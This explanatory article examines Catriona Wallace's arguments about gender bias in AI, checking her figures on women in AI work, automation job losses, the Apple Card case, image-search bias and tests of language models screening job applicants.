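# Catriona Wallace on gender, diversity and bias in artificial intelligence

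## Who Catriona Wallace is and what she argues

Catriona Wallace is an Australian technology entrepreneur, author and public speaker who founded Flamingo AI, which made chatbots for financial services firms. Since at least 2019 she has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) takes on the biases of its mostly male developers and of the historical records it is trained on, and that this harms women and minorities. Her remedy is usually called responsible AI, which means building and using AI under ethical principles, with people answerable for the results.

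### From the police to Flamingo AI

Wallace spent about four years in the New South Wales police. In Kylie Ahern's profile for The Brilliant, she traces her interest in organisations to that time, when the force struck her as "pretty dysfunctional" and she wondered whether technology could improve it. She left in 1990 and later earned a PhD at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) on computers as a substitute for human leaders. In *Do We Have Unconscious Bias in AI?* (2019), an interview with the speakers' agency Speakers Corner, she described the thesis as an attempt to model statistically when machines lead better than people do. Her interest in ethics seems to have come later, from running a company. She told The Brilliant that while working at Flamingo, she kept noticing that the people developing or using AI knew nothing about its ethics.

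She launched Flamingo in 2014 (she has also given the year as 2013), built it up from New York and listed it on the Australian Securities Exchange in 2016. By her account, it was the second woman-led company ever to list there. "Woman-led" here means that both the chief executive and the chair were women, according to SXSW Sydney's speaker page, *Catriona Wallace*.

Flamingo AI ended badly as a business. Wallace stepped down as chief executive in February 2019, and by May 2020 its market value was $1.1 million, according to Business News Australia's *Last dance for Flamingo AI with all assets to be sold*. After a sale to one buyer fell through, another agreed to pay $500,000 in cash, according to the trade-press report *Flamingo agrees sale to BDNM*. None of this affects whether she is right about bias, but the phrase "exited in 2020" in her SXSW biography gives a rosier impression of what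 happened.

In 2020 she started Ethical AI Advisory, a consulting firm that she told Startup Daily would help companies design and deploy AI ethically. It later became part of the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches ethics and accountability in AI systems, and Wallace became a director there. She had already been working with the institute; she worked with boards and executives while its staff trained engineers and data scientists. In July 2022 she founded the Responsible Metaverse Alliance. According to its *About Us* page, it advises politicians and regulators on the harms of the metaverse (shared three-dimensional virtual worlds), with particular concern for women, children and the vulnerable.

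Wallace bases much of her argument on her experience of raising money for Flamingo. She told Speakers Corner that one investment group offered $1 million on condition that "the female CEO takes her nose ring out", and that she bought a bigger one the next day. Another group said it had meant to invest until it learned that the chief executive was a woman. One investor was too distracted by her "beautiful dress" to concentrate on the pitch, and another thought the pitch would go better if she brushed her hair. In The Brilliant she adds that she works "150% harder" than her male equivalents to establish credibility and uses the title "Dr" when she meets investors. She also says there that about 2 per cent of venture capital goes to businesses led by women.

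Wallace does not name the investors, so outsiders cannot check the remarks, but there is no particular reason to doubt her account. The remarks are evidence of prejudice among the people who fund technology companies, so they are relevant to who gets to build AI. They don't show how the finished software affects women, and for that she needs to explain how software picks up bias.

### How a system learns, and where bias gets in

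A bank that wants software to set credit limits can use machine learning instead of having a programmer write the rules by hand. The bank gives the program thousands of old files, called the training data. Each file holds some facts about a customer (income, debts, length of credit history) and the limit that a loan officer set. The program computes a limit for each file, compares it with the limit on record, and adjusts the weight it puts on each fact to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, it has a formula that reproduces the old decisions fairly well, and the bank applies that formula to new customers.

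If the loan officers gave women lower limits than men with the same finances, a formula that accurately reproduces their decisions will do the same, even if nobody writes a rule about women. Deleting the customer's sex from the files may not prevent this, because other information, such as length of credit history, can act as a proxy, meaning that it partly stands in for sex or race.

Wallace explained machine learning in similar but looser terms in UNSW Business School's *The Business of AI*, a podcast from about 2021. She called it software that learns on its own, without humans reprogramming it, and gets smarter with every task. Many systems in use do not improve with every task; they stop learning when their training ends and keep the same formula until someone retrains them. If anything, this helps her case, because a pattern from old data then remains until someone looks for it.

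In the Speakers Corner interview she separated "bias in coding and bias in data". The first, builder bias, comes from the assumptions and choices of the people who design, code and test a system, including what the software should predict, which facts it may use and whom to test it on. A team whose members have all had unbroken careers might treat a gap in a CV as a warning sign and never notice that the rule disadvantages mothers. Data bias comes from training data that record past discrimination or leave groups out. Wallace mentions both problems in the podcast, saying that historical financial and health data contain society's existing biases and that women or minority groups may be missing from them. Either type of bias can produce a biased outcome, a result that is systematically worse for one group, whatever anyone intended.

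Bias from the development team and bias from the data overlap, because people also choose the data. *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* (Bano and Zowghi, 2026), written for Australia's national science agency, describes the whole process as a chain of human decisions. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. For example, hiring more women onto a team does not by itself change the data on past credit decisions.

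### The argument

Wallace tends to give her argument in pieces, a figure in one interview and an anecdote in the next. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Few women build AI. Men write most of the code (90 per cent of coders, in her 2019 figure) and hold most of the leadership positions.
2. The data that AI systems learn from record an unequal past.
3. AI systems repeat both the assumptions of their builders and the inequalities in their data, and they do it at scale.
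4. Women and minorities lose by this, through unfair decisions and through the loss of jobs.
5. So the teams that build AI, the data they use and the governance around them all have to change.

Wallace's argument depends very little on intent and much more on scale. She told Speakers Corner that machines absorb bias "consciously or not", and told The Brilliant that people who were ignorant of the dangers were not necessarily using AI irresponsibly. A biased lending formula can harm every applicant, whereas a prejudiced loan officer can harm only the customers he serves. In the UNSW podcast, she warned that biased historical data will "hard code at scale all of society's existing ills", and gave the example of the Apple Card, a credit card that drew complaints of lower limits for wives than for husbands.

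The claims about builders and about data describe separate causes of the same result, though the list reads as a single chain. An all-female team that trained a system on the bank's old files would get the same formula as an all-male team, unless somebody on the team thought to check it. The case for changing the teams therefore also depends on women being more likely to check, or better at seeing what is wrong.

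Wallace comes close to making that claim outright. In an interview titled *Dr Catriona Wallace On The Importance Of Embracing AI and Digital Change* (Foyster, 2022), she called for women "at the table" to design the technology, assess whether data sets represent women properly, and monitor the results for harm. The claim is plausible, but it is an empirical one about how teams behave, and she offers no evidence for it in that interview.

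Her claim about employment also fits awkwardly into this chain of argument. Unbiased software can still put call-centre workers out of a job, and if most of those workers are women, the losses will fall mainly on women. The claim therefore needs its own support.

### Interviews, two books and a survey

Most of this record consists of interviews, panels and podcasts, in which speakers seldom give references, but it also includes two books. In *Checkmate Humanity* (2022), Wallace and her co-authors, chiefly the UNSW academics Sam Kirshner and Richard Vidgen, offer what they call the world's first taxonomy of AI harms, running from harm to individuals up to the destruction of humanity. The book includes chapters on the metaverse, automated decisions and regulation. According to the publisher's description, AI by itself "can do nothing" and gains the power to harm once a company or government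 builds it into its decisions. This emphasis on organisations fits Wallace's interest in boards and governance better than it fits her remarks about coders.

In *Rapid Transformation*, Wallace (2025) turned to leadership more broadly. She recommends ancient and indigenous ritual, altered states of consciousness (including those induced by psychedelics) and emerging technologies such as AI. The primary research listed in the book's contents is on psychedelic use in Australia and the United States.

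Wallace does not appear to have published an empirical study of bias in AI. The nearest thing is the 2021 Responsible AI Index, which Ethical AI Advisory and the Gradient Institute launched with corporate sponsors. It covered 416 organisations operating in Australia. IAG, an insurer and one of the sponsors, reported that only 8 per cent of them were at the "Maturing" stage of responsible AI. According to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*, about half had an AI strategy, but only 32 per cent believed they were capable of implementing responsible AI. The index measures what organisations do and how they see themselves, so a score doesn't show whether an organisation's AI systems disadvantage women. Testing Wallace's claims about biased outcomes requires other people's research.

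### From bias to existential risk

In 2019 Wallace emphasised bias and diversity. In Westpac's *Ethics, diversity key as AI takes hold* (2019), an interview published that July, she urged organisations not to wait for governments before tackling AI ethics and the diversity problems that come with wider use. That November she described the "hard coding of bias" into machines as a huge challenge, and worried that AI would further disempower underserved communities.

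Much of the UNSW podcast, about two years later, is about bias and the principles for avoiding it. But Wallace then brought up existential risk, the chance that something destroys humanity or ruins its long-term potential, without the host asking. She called it a "much bigger risk" and said that being refused a credit card was a small matter by comparison. Her later change in emphasis was therefore less sudden than the headlines of her interviews suggest.

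On the podcast, Wallace misstated the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. She said AI had a one in six chance of destroying humanity, or coming near it, by the end of the century, and that the other main risks each stood at one in a thousand or less. Ord puts the risk from AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years and the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. One in six is his total for all existential risks. Her 2025 figure of "one-in-ten" matches his estimate for AI, but she speaks of humanity "being wiped out", while Ord also counts futures in which people survive with their prospects permanently ruined.

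Generative AI, which produces text and images, let her join the two concerns. In October 2023 she spoke on a panel about AI and gender inequity at SXSW Sydney, a technology and culture festival (Duthie, 2023, *SXSW Panel Recap*). Wallace said that humanity had released a "superpower" into the world, that it was "full of bias", and that the entrepreneurs behind it were unsure what it was learning.

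On the same panel, she gave Siri and Alexa as examples of artificial general intelligence. The term normally means a machine that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and neither assistant came near that. She also said that about eight "super-intelligent computers" already existed, apparently confusing supercomputers, which are only very fast, with superintelligence. These errors are a reason to check her technical statements before relying on them, though they do not affect her point about bias.

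By August 2025 Wallace was ranking the risk explicitly, telling a business audience that "AI is the number one existential risk we face today" (Foyster, 2025, *Dr Catriona Wallace Urges Responsible AI Leadership at SAP NOW*). *Dr. Catriona Wallace on AI’s Existential Risks* (Foyster, 2025), from two months later, appears to be her latest public statement of the case. It groups the dangers under four headings: multiplier effects, bad actors, AI systems that make decisions autonomously, and accidents with misaligned technology, meaning systems that don't behave as people want. Bias is listed under multiplier effects, between misinformation and conflict, as one of the things AI amplifies.

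In the same interview, she said that there had been progress for women since she founded her company, but not enough, and that women bring "empathy, collaboration, and moral courage" to the field. In 2022 she had wanted women in AI for particular jobs, such as checking data sets and watching for harm. Her later reason is about character and would be much harder to test.

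## Who builds AI and whose jobs it replaces

In 2019, Wallace said that 90 per cent of AI coders were men and that 90 per cent of the jobs lost to automation would belong to women and minorities. The figure for coders was about right for AI researchers at the time but too high for the field as a whole. The figure for jobs has no traceable source. Later research supports the claim that women and minorities face a higher risk, but not a gap as large as the figure implies.

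### One woman in ten

Wallace repeatedly put women's share at about 10 per cent or less, but the group she was describing changed. In July 2019 she told Westpac that men, "typically young males", did 90 per cent of the coding. In the Speakers Corner interview that November, she said men were 90 per cent of AI coders and women held fewer than 10 per cent of high-tech jobs worldwide, a far larger group. Around April 2020, she wrote on Cisco's blog that women made up "less than 10 percent of coders in the AI sector". About a year later she told The Brilliant that women were "one in 10 in artificial intelligence", referring to the whole field rather than just coders, and fewer than that in leadership.

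She cites no source in any of these places. Her figure most likely comes from estimates published in 2018 and 2019, most of them about researchers. According to GeekWire, the Canadian company Element AI found in 2018 that 13 per cent of AI researchers in the United States were women. *The women putting the intelligence in artificial intelligence* (Waycott and Johal, 2023) cites a 2019 report by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, which put women at 12 per cent of AI researchers and 6 per cent of professional software developers. *Tech Talk* (Dale, 2021) quotes the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, which found that women were 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google. The Google figure matches hers, but it covers only AI research staff at one company.

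The best-known estimate of the time, published by the World Economic Forum and LinkedIn in 2018, was much higher, with women making up 22 per cent of AI professionals worldwide. It counted LinkedIn members whom the site classified as working in AI, many of whom were not coders. According to WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026), a compilation of other people's research, 19 per cent of them worked in education, and fewer than half of either sex listed machine-learning skills. Women's Agenda's *It’s a male-dominated AI world*, which reports on a series of discussions that included Wallace, cites the 22 per cent figure and adds that experts thought the share in technical roles could be "much, much lower". The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, used a model to estimate that women were 35 per cent of the AI workforce in selected member countries between 2018 and 2020. Estimates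 for roughly the same years run from 10 to 35 per cent, depending on who counts as working in AI.

The newest figures vary almost as much. Several come from an August 2026 LinkedIn study, which Burleigh (2026) reported for Fortune in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*.

| Group | Place and year | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn | Worldwide, 2024 | 30.5% | WomenTech Network |
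| AI professionals on LinkedIn | United States, 2025 | 34.3% | WomenTech Network |
| New hires into AI roles | United States, 2025 | 26% | Burleigh |
| New hires as "member of technical staff" | United States, 2025 | 18% | Burleigh |
| New doctorates in AI | United States, 2024 | 17.3% (51 of 295) | WomenTech Network |
| Top executives at AI companies | 27 countries, 2026 | 13% | Burleigh |

Many AI companies give the title "member of technical staff" to the engineers and researchers who build their models, so this group comes closest to what Wallace means by coders. Roughly four in five is a better estimate of the share of men in this group today than nine in ten. Women still make up roughly one in ten top executives. Tech.eu's *She Shapes AI* reports that women hold 10 per cent of AI executive leadership roles and 22 per cent of product, engineering and science roles.

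It is harder to tell whether women's share of AI jobs is growing. Fortune (2026) suggests the gap is closing because women were 12 per cent of machine-learning engineers in 2018 and are 30.5 per cent of AI professionals today, but these are different groups. Even the rise from 22 to 30 per cent on LinkedIn may be partly due to a change of method. The 2018 study put women's share between 21 and 23 per cent for four years, while a later LinkedIn series starts at about 26 per cent in 2016. According to WomenTech Network, women's share of technical staff fell from 23 per cent in 2021 to 19 per cent by May 2026.

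The difference between one in ten and one in five matters for Wallace's argument. If a company picks a team of five at random and a tenth of the people available are women, the chance of an all-male team is 59 per cent (0.9⁵). If a fifth are women, the chance drops to 33 per cent, so all-male teams would still be common but no longer the majority.

### How an all-male team could produce a biased system

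On the Cisco blog, Wallace gives an example of how a builder's assumptions get into software. A coder who tags pictures may believe that professors are men in tweed suits, and the system then learns that association. However, companies often pay other people to label pictures, so the share of men among coders is weak evidence of who does the tagging. Wallace herself spoke in 2023 about underpaid workers in Kenya who clean data sets, Duthie reported.

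A stronger case for builder bias starts from the decisions a development team makes. The team chooses which problems to work on, and Waycott and Johal point out that innovators may overlook activities that mostly women perform. The team also has to define success in a form the computer can measure. If it builds software to pick staff for promotion and chooses hours worked as the sign of a good employee, the software will mark down part-time workers, most of whom are women, even if every record is complete and accurate. The team then decides what to test. According to Dale, voice recognition has repeatedly proved less accurate for women than for men, and men who test a product on their own voices could easily miss this. Dale objects to treating half the world's population as an "edge case", the engineering term for a rare situation that a product may handle badly.

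Here too, the case for changing the team depends on women noticing such problems more often than men. Julia Stamm, founder of She Shapes AI, a group that promotes women in the field, told Tech.eu that "women tend to ask better questions", which may be true but needs evidence.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested a version of the question with about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29 per cent of whom were women. Around four in five of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with more experience.

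Every engineer had to write a program to predict a person's mathematics performance from the biographical details on a job application. The training data came from an OECD survey in which adults sat a standardised test, so the researchers knew the real scores. Each program predicted scores for 20,000 new people, for a total of about 8.2 million predictions. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex, to see whether the predicted score changed.

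The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- One group got biased data, a sample that left people out in a realistic, non-random way. (An employer's records have this problem if they cover only the people it chose to hire.)
- Another got data without this problem.
- Another got the biased data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last got the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

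Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less scattered, but did little to reduce bias. The technical paper helped the engineers who understood it. Most engineers did not follow its advice, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

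Most importantly for Wallace, Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased code than men. They also found no evidence of less biased code from engineers from minorities, or from engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test of how strongly people associate men with careers. About 116 of the engineers were women, or roughly 29 in each group, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, though it was less likely to miss a large one.

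The experiment did find one advantage in mixing men and women. Averaging a man's program with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's, because two men's prediction errors tended to go in the same direction, whereas a man's and a woman's did not. If two programs each have a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, their average has a typical error of *s* × √((1 + *r*)/2). To take hypothetical numbers, if each program has a typical error of 10 points, averaging reduces it to 8.9 points when the correlation is 0.6 and to 7.1 when it is zero.

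This does improve accuracy, but Wallace is talking about bias. If both programs score women 5 points too low, their average will too. Averaging removes the mistakes that differ from person to person but leaves the ones people share, including any they all pick up from the same data.

Wallace has a good reply to the experiment as a whole. Cowgill and colleagues chose the problem, the measure of success and the data before any engineer began, and each engineer worked alone. They therefore tested whether women write fairer code from the same materials, but not whether women would have picked a different problem, asked for better data or refused to release the product. Most of the work that Wallace wanted women to do in 2022, such as checking data sets, comes before or after the coding. Who selects and checks the data matters a lot if the data cause most of the harm.

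This reply, however, shifts the argument from coders, whom her figure describes, to the people who commission and oversee their work. It is also largely untested. No later experiment appears to compare mixed teams with all-male ones by how biased their finished systems are, and other evidence is indirect. For example, INTA's *The AI Gender Gap* (2025), an interview published by a trademark association, includes the claim that organisations with women among their senior leaders are 60 per cent more likely to have an AI ethics code. Such organisations may differ in many other ways, and a code may not change what the software does.

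### Where the job figures come from

Wallace stated her claim about jobs more firmly as 2019 went on. In July, Westpac reported her "citing predictions" that women and minority groups would hold 90 per cent of the jobs set to be automated. In November, she told Speakers Corner flatly that 90 per cent of the lost jobs "will be those of women and minorities". She did not say who had made the predictions, and no published forecast seems to contain the figure.

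The totals she gave with it are easier to trace. She said that AI would remove 1.8 million jobs and create 2.3 million, over two years in the July version and over 12 months in the November one. *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017), a press release from the market research firm Gartner, gives both numbers as a forecast for 2020 alone. It also includes her figure of 6.2 billion hours of saved work, which Gartner forecast for 2021 and she expected within a year. She almost certainly got these figures from Gartner, directly or at second hand.

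Gartner does not break the job losses down by sex or race. It expected manufacturing, where most workers are men, to be worst affected, and it expected demand for workers to keep growing in health care and education, where many women work. If anything, these forecasts are evidence against her 90 per cent figure.

Her point about the new jobs is better. Brard (2021) reported in *Flamingo Ai Founder Dr Catriona Wallace On AI And The Future* that she told a Sydney technology conference in 2019 that the 1.8 million people who lost their jobs would not simply move into the 2.3 million new ones. A net gain of half a million jobs does little to help a call-centre worker who cannot do any of the new jobs. Wallace named call centres as especially vulnerable, and she had reason to know because her company sold chatbots.

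In October 2023, Wallace said that AI would replace 80 million jobs, mostly affecting women, according to Duthie's paraphrase. The World Economic Forum had forecast that year that 83 million jobs could disappear over five years and 69 million new ones could emerge, according to Business Today (2026). This forecast may be her source, but that is unconfirmed. If it is, the remark as reported omits the 69 million new jobs.

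### How unequal the risk would have to be

A share of 90 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many workers belong to the group. "Women and minorities" is a large group, and for a worldwide claim it is unclear who the minorities are. In an imaginary workforce of 450 women, 150 men from minorities and 300 other men, women and minorities are two thirds of the workers, so if everybody ran the same risk they would suffer about 67 of every 100 job losses. If 100 people lost their jobs and 90 of them were women or minorities, that group's risk would be 15 per cent (90 out of 600), which is 4.5 times the 3.3 per cent risk for the other men (10 out of 300).

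Forecasts made before and after her claim showed a smaller gap between women and men. In 2018 the accounting firm PwC expected women to lose jobs first, because so many do clerical work. But it noted that women are concentrated in education and health, which are harder to automate, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Among workers under 25, PwC rated 46 per cent of men's jobs as potentially automatable, against 26 per cent of women's. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2023 that American women were 1.5 times as likely as men to need a new occupation by 2030, according to Fortune (2023).

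The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published more detailed figures in 2025. Its researchers used nearly 30,000 job descriptions, surveys of workers, expert reviews and AI models to rate how much of each occupation generative AI could do. Clerical work is the most exposed. Jobs in the most exposed category make up 4.7 per cent of women's employment worldwide and 2.4 per cent of men's, according to UN News (2025). The gap is wider in high-income countries, where the shares are 9.6 per cent for women and 3.5 per cent for men, according to the ILO's press release as reposted by eTrade for all.

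Women are therefore about twice as exposed as men worldwide and 2.7 times as exposed in rich countries. If the rich-country rates applied to the imaginary workforce, and minority men ran the same risk as other men, women and minorities would hold 82 per cent of the most exposed jobs, which is not far from her figure of 90. However, their risk would be only 2.3 times that of the other men, about half of what her figure requires. The share looks high mainly because the group is so big.

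### Exposure and actual job losses

A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not an employer then cuts the job. The ILO's researchers wrote that few jobs consist entirely of tasks that AI can automate and that "transformation of jobs is the most likely impact". People often lose this distinction when they repeat the figures. INTA, for instance, cites the ILO for the statement that women are "three times more likely than men to lose their jobs" to AI, but the ILO compared exposure, not job losses. A further ILO brief, from March 2026, found that 29 per cent of female-dominated occupations were exposed, against 16 per cent of male-dominated ones, according to Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report*. These figures can also be misread, because they are shares of occupations, which can employ very different numbers of people.

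The figure closest to Wallace's comes from research that also considers what would happen to workers who lost their jobs. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) counted 37.1 million American workers in highly exposed jobs. They judged that about 70 per cent of these were in occupations whose workers could generally manage a change of job, and classed 6.1 million as poorly placed to adapt. Women make up 86 per cent of those 6.1 million, according to CBS News. If a third of the men in that group belonged to minorities, as in the imaginary workforce, women and minorities together would make up about 91 per cent of it.

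Wallace cannot have had this figure in 2019, and it measures vulnerability, not jobs lost. The size of the group also depends on the cutoff the researchers choose. Another version of the study, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, puts it at 3.3 million people. Still, the figure suggests a defensible version of her claim, that the people AI could hurt most are overwhelmingly women.

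Evidence of losses that have already happened is much thinner. Women's employment in the United States was at a record high in 2026, according to ZipRecruiter's *Record-High Women’s Employment Meets the AI Stress Test*. That total could conceal AI-related cuts in clerical work if other sectors were hiring, but it is hard to reconcile with a large wave of losses that has already fallen mostly on women. Official American projections cited by WomenTech Network show the number of customer service representatives, the occupation closest to Wallace's call centres, declining slowly, by 5.5 per cent between 2024 and 2034.

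Wallace's worry about who gets the new jobs has held up better than her percentages. Burleigh reported that women made up 26 per cent of hires into American AI roles in 2025 but half of hires into other roles. The typical advertised salary was about $177,000 a year for AI jobs, compared with $80,000 for other jobs. According to Brookings Institution research that Fortune described in 2026, men in jobs highly exposed to AI are likely to move to another job, whereas women are more likely to leave the labour market.

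## How past data carry bias into AI, and the examples she uses

Wallace is right that a system trained on old records can repeat the discrimination in them, but some of her examples are weaker than her general point. Researchers have confirmed that image searches under-represent women. Investigators found no support for her explanation of the Apple Card case, and her figure of 85 per cent for faulty AI projects was a forecast. Recent tests of language models have found bias both for and against women, and the newer models often favour women when screening job applicants.

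### Missing people and unfair records

When Wallace explained data bias to UNSW Business School, she ran together two problems, missing people and unfair records, that need different solutions.

Suppose a hospital wants software to recommend a drug dose, and the right dose is 10 milligrams for men and 7 for women. The training data cover 900 men and 100 women but do not record anyone's sex. A program that minimises squared error will recommend the average, 9.7 milligrams. That is 0.3 too low for men and 2.7 too high for women, so the error is nine times as large for women. With equal numbers of men and women, the dose would be 8.5 and the error 1.5 for both. Recording each patient's sex would remove the error.

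More decisions by the bank's loan officers would not correct the program's bias, because they would only add examples of women getting lower limits. Wallace told Westpac that the person who supplies the data "effectively acts as a teacher" (the reporter's paraphrase) and can pass on a bias without knowing it. The bank could instead train the program on whether customers repaid their loans. This would avoid copying the officers' opinions, but the bank would have no repayment records for the women it had turned away.

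### Hairstyles and chief executives

Wallace illustrated bias in data by telling Speakers Corner readers to search Google Images for "unprofessional hairstyles" and then for "professional hairstyles". The comparison became famous in April 2016, when a business student, Bonnie Kamona, posted both sets of results on Twitter. The "unprofessional" pictures were mostly of Black women with natural hair, and the "professional" ones were mostly of white women.

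A search engine chooses pictures partly by the words around them. Many of the "unprofessional" pictures came from pages where Black writers were discussing or protesting the idea that their hair was unsuitable for an office. The search engine matched the words whether or not the writer agreed with them. This is a good example of data bias because the results could reflect the prejudice without anyone at Google sharing it. Search results change, so the same test may give quite different results now.

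Wallace's other example was a search for the world's best CEOs, which she told Westpac would give images of "90 per cent white males". This seems to have been a rough estimate. Such a result might also be accurate, at least about sex, since women ran only 33 of the 500 largest American companies on Fortune's list in 2019. Researchers can tell whether a search engine reflects inequality accurately or exaggerates it by comparing the images with employment statistics.

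Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson made this comparison for 45 occupations in 2015. Women were 11 per cent of the people in Google's image results for "CEO" but 27 per cent of American chief executives, a group that includes the heads of small firms. That gap was unusually large. Across all the occupations, the images matched the real proportions fairly closely, though they exaggerated stereotypes somewhat. By 2022 the results for "CEO" were more balanced, but Yunhe Feng and Chirag Shah found that adding "United States" to the search brought the bias back.

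The largest study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), examined more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, covering 3,495 social categories such as "nurse" and "banker". Gender bias was more common in images than in text from the same sites, and women were more under-represented in images than in American census data. In an experiment, people who searched for pictures of occupations held more biased beliefs afterwards than people who searched for written descriptions. The study is much better evidence for Wallace's point than her own searches. Its findings also matter for AI more broadly, because developers train image generators on pictures from the internet.

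### The Apple Card

Wallace's main example of data bias is the credit card that Apple launched in August 2019. She said in the UNSW podcast that husbands and wives had applied with identical financial details. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak got ten times his wife's credit limit, she said, "because the machines had been trained that women have a higher credit risk". She first named Apple's partner as Wells Fargo, but later in the interview correctly named Goldman Sachs.

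Wozniak reported the tenfold figure himself and added, in a tweet quoted by PaymentsJournal, that he and his wife had no separate bank accounts, credit cards or assets. He was responding to David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur whose limit was 20 times his wife's. Their complaints prompted an investigation by the state's bank regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, which published its findings in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

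The department reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. It also analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, a statistical method that can compare men's and women's results while holding other facts about them constant. It looked for deliberate discrimination and for disparate impact, the legal term for a rule that never mentions sex but still produces unequal results. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind, and women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. For every complaint, the bank could give lawful reasons for its decision, such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments.

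Couples who shared their money often had different credit records. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Many couples work around this by adding one spouse as an authorised user of the other's card, but the Apple Card did not allow it. Each spouse had to apply alone and got a limit based on their own record.

A tenfold gap in credit limits can arise even if the bank has no information about sex. Suppose a bank sets limits at $1,000 for each year of credit history in the applicant's own name. A husband with 20 years of history gets $20,000. His wife, who mostly used his cards and has had her own for only 2 years, gets $2,000. A man with 2 years of history would also get $2,000, so a regression comparing people with equal histories would find no difference between the sexes. But if men averaged 15 years of history and women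 10, women's limits would be $5,000 lower on average, and length of history would be a proxy for sex.

The department's findings do not rule out such a gap, because the department compared people with equivalent credit characteristics and did not publish average limits for men and women. It also explained why those characteristics might differ between men and women. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s, American women typically needed a man to co-sign for credit, even if they worked full-time. The department wrote that income, assets and credit history still reflect past discrimination, and that lenders can carry that discrimination forward when they develop and test new models on old lending data.

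The department accepted Wallace's general argument but found nothing to support her account of this case. The bank had a programme to keep sex out of its model, and there is no evidence that the model learned to treat women as riskier borrowers.

The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Customers had to wait six months to appeal their limits, and American law required lenders to explain refusals but not low limits. Within days of the publicity, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'. This part of the case supports Wallace's principle of contestability, that people should be able to challenge decisions made by AI.

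Wallace could have known about the findings when she recorded the podcast. She mentioned $124 million for AI in the latest federal budget, which the Australian government announced in May 2021, two months after the department published its report. A later podcast, UNSW Business School's *Responsible AI*, repeated her example. Its host said the algorithm was much more generous to men but did not mention the investigation.

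### Gartner's 85 per cent

Wallace also cited a Gartner prediction, but she worded it differently each time. In July 2019, Westpac reported her saying that 85 per cent of AI "outcomes" over the next two years would lead to errors and mistakes. That November, she told Speakers Corner that 85 per cent of AI "projects" would contain erroneous outcomes, largely because of the data.

The original is a February 2018 press release, in which Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85 per cent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes due to bias in data, algorithms or the teams responsible". Wallace's November version is close to this but mostly blames the data. Her July version is a far stronger claim. If 100 projects each make 10,000 decisions, and 85 of them make one biased decision each, then 85 per cent of projects have delivered an erroneous outcome, but only 85 decisions in a million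 are wrong.

The figure was a forecast, and Gartner's press release does not say how the firm reached it or what counts as an erroneous outcome. Little could be measured at the time, since only 4 per cent of the chief information officers Gartner surveyed had put AI into use. Nobody appears to have checked the prediction after 2022. The figure is evidence that a well-known research firm was worried about bias, but it does not measure how common bias was.

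### Data workers and language models

In 2023 Wallace called the cleaning of data sets by underpaid Kenyans "ghost work", according to Duthie. In January of that year, Time magazine had reported that an OpenAI contractor paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse, so that OpenAI could filter such material out of ChatGPT. This work is relevant to her argument about data because it is one way developers change what a model learns from the internet, though poor pay is a different harm from a biased outcome.

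ChatGPT is built on a language model, a system that learns to predict the next word by training on an enormous amount of text, including plenty of prejudiced text. Developers then train the model further, often on answers that people have written or rated, to make it more useful and less offensive. Both stages affect the model's behaviour, so we can't predict from the original text alone which group it will favour.

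### Tests on job applicants

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested six fairly small models on 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, the model had to choose whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified. The researchers then swapped the order of the two names to see whether the choice changed.

| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, order swapped |
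|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most of the models tend to favour men, but three of the six chose women more often in the original order, and four did when the order was swapped. Ministral's choices depended almost entirely on the order. The two models with stable results, Qwen and Llama 3.1, favoured men.

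The types of job the models chose women for are better evidence for Wallace. Llama 3.1 chose the woman for 31 per cent of construction jobs and 50 per cent of jobs in personal care. Across broad occupational groups, it chose women more often where explicit requests for women were more common in the advertisements (a strong correlation of 0.84), and the pattern remained when the researchers excluded the advertisements with such requests. When they adjusted each model to choose women half the time, five of the six picked women for lower-paid jobs on average. However, making a model choose between two identical candidates can turn a very slight preference into a large gap.

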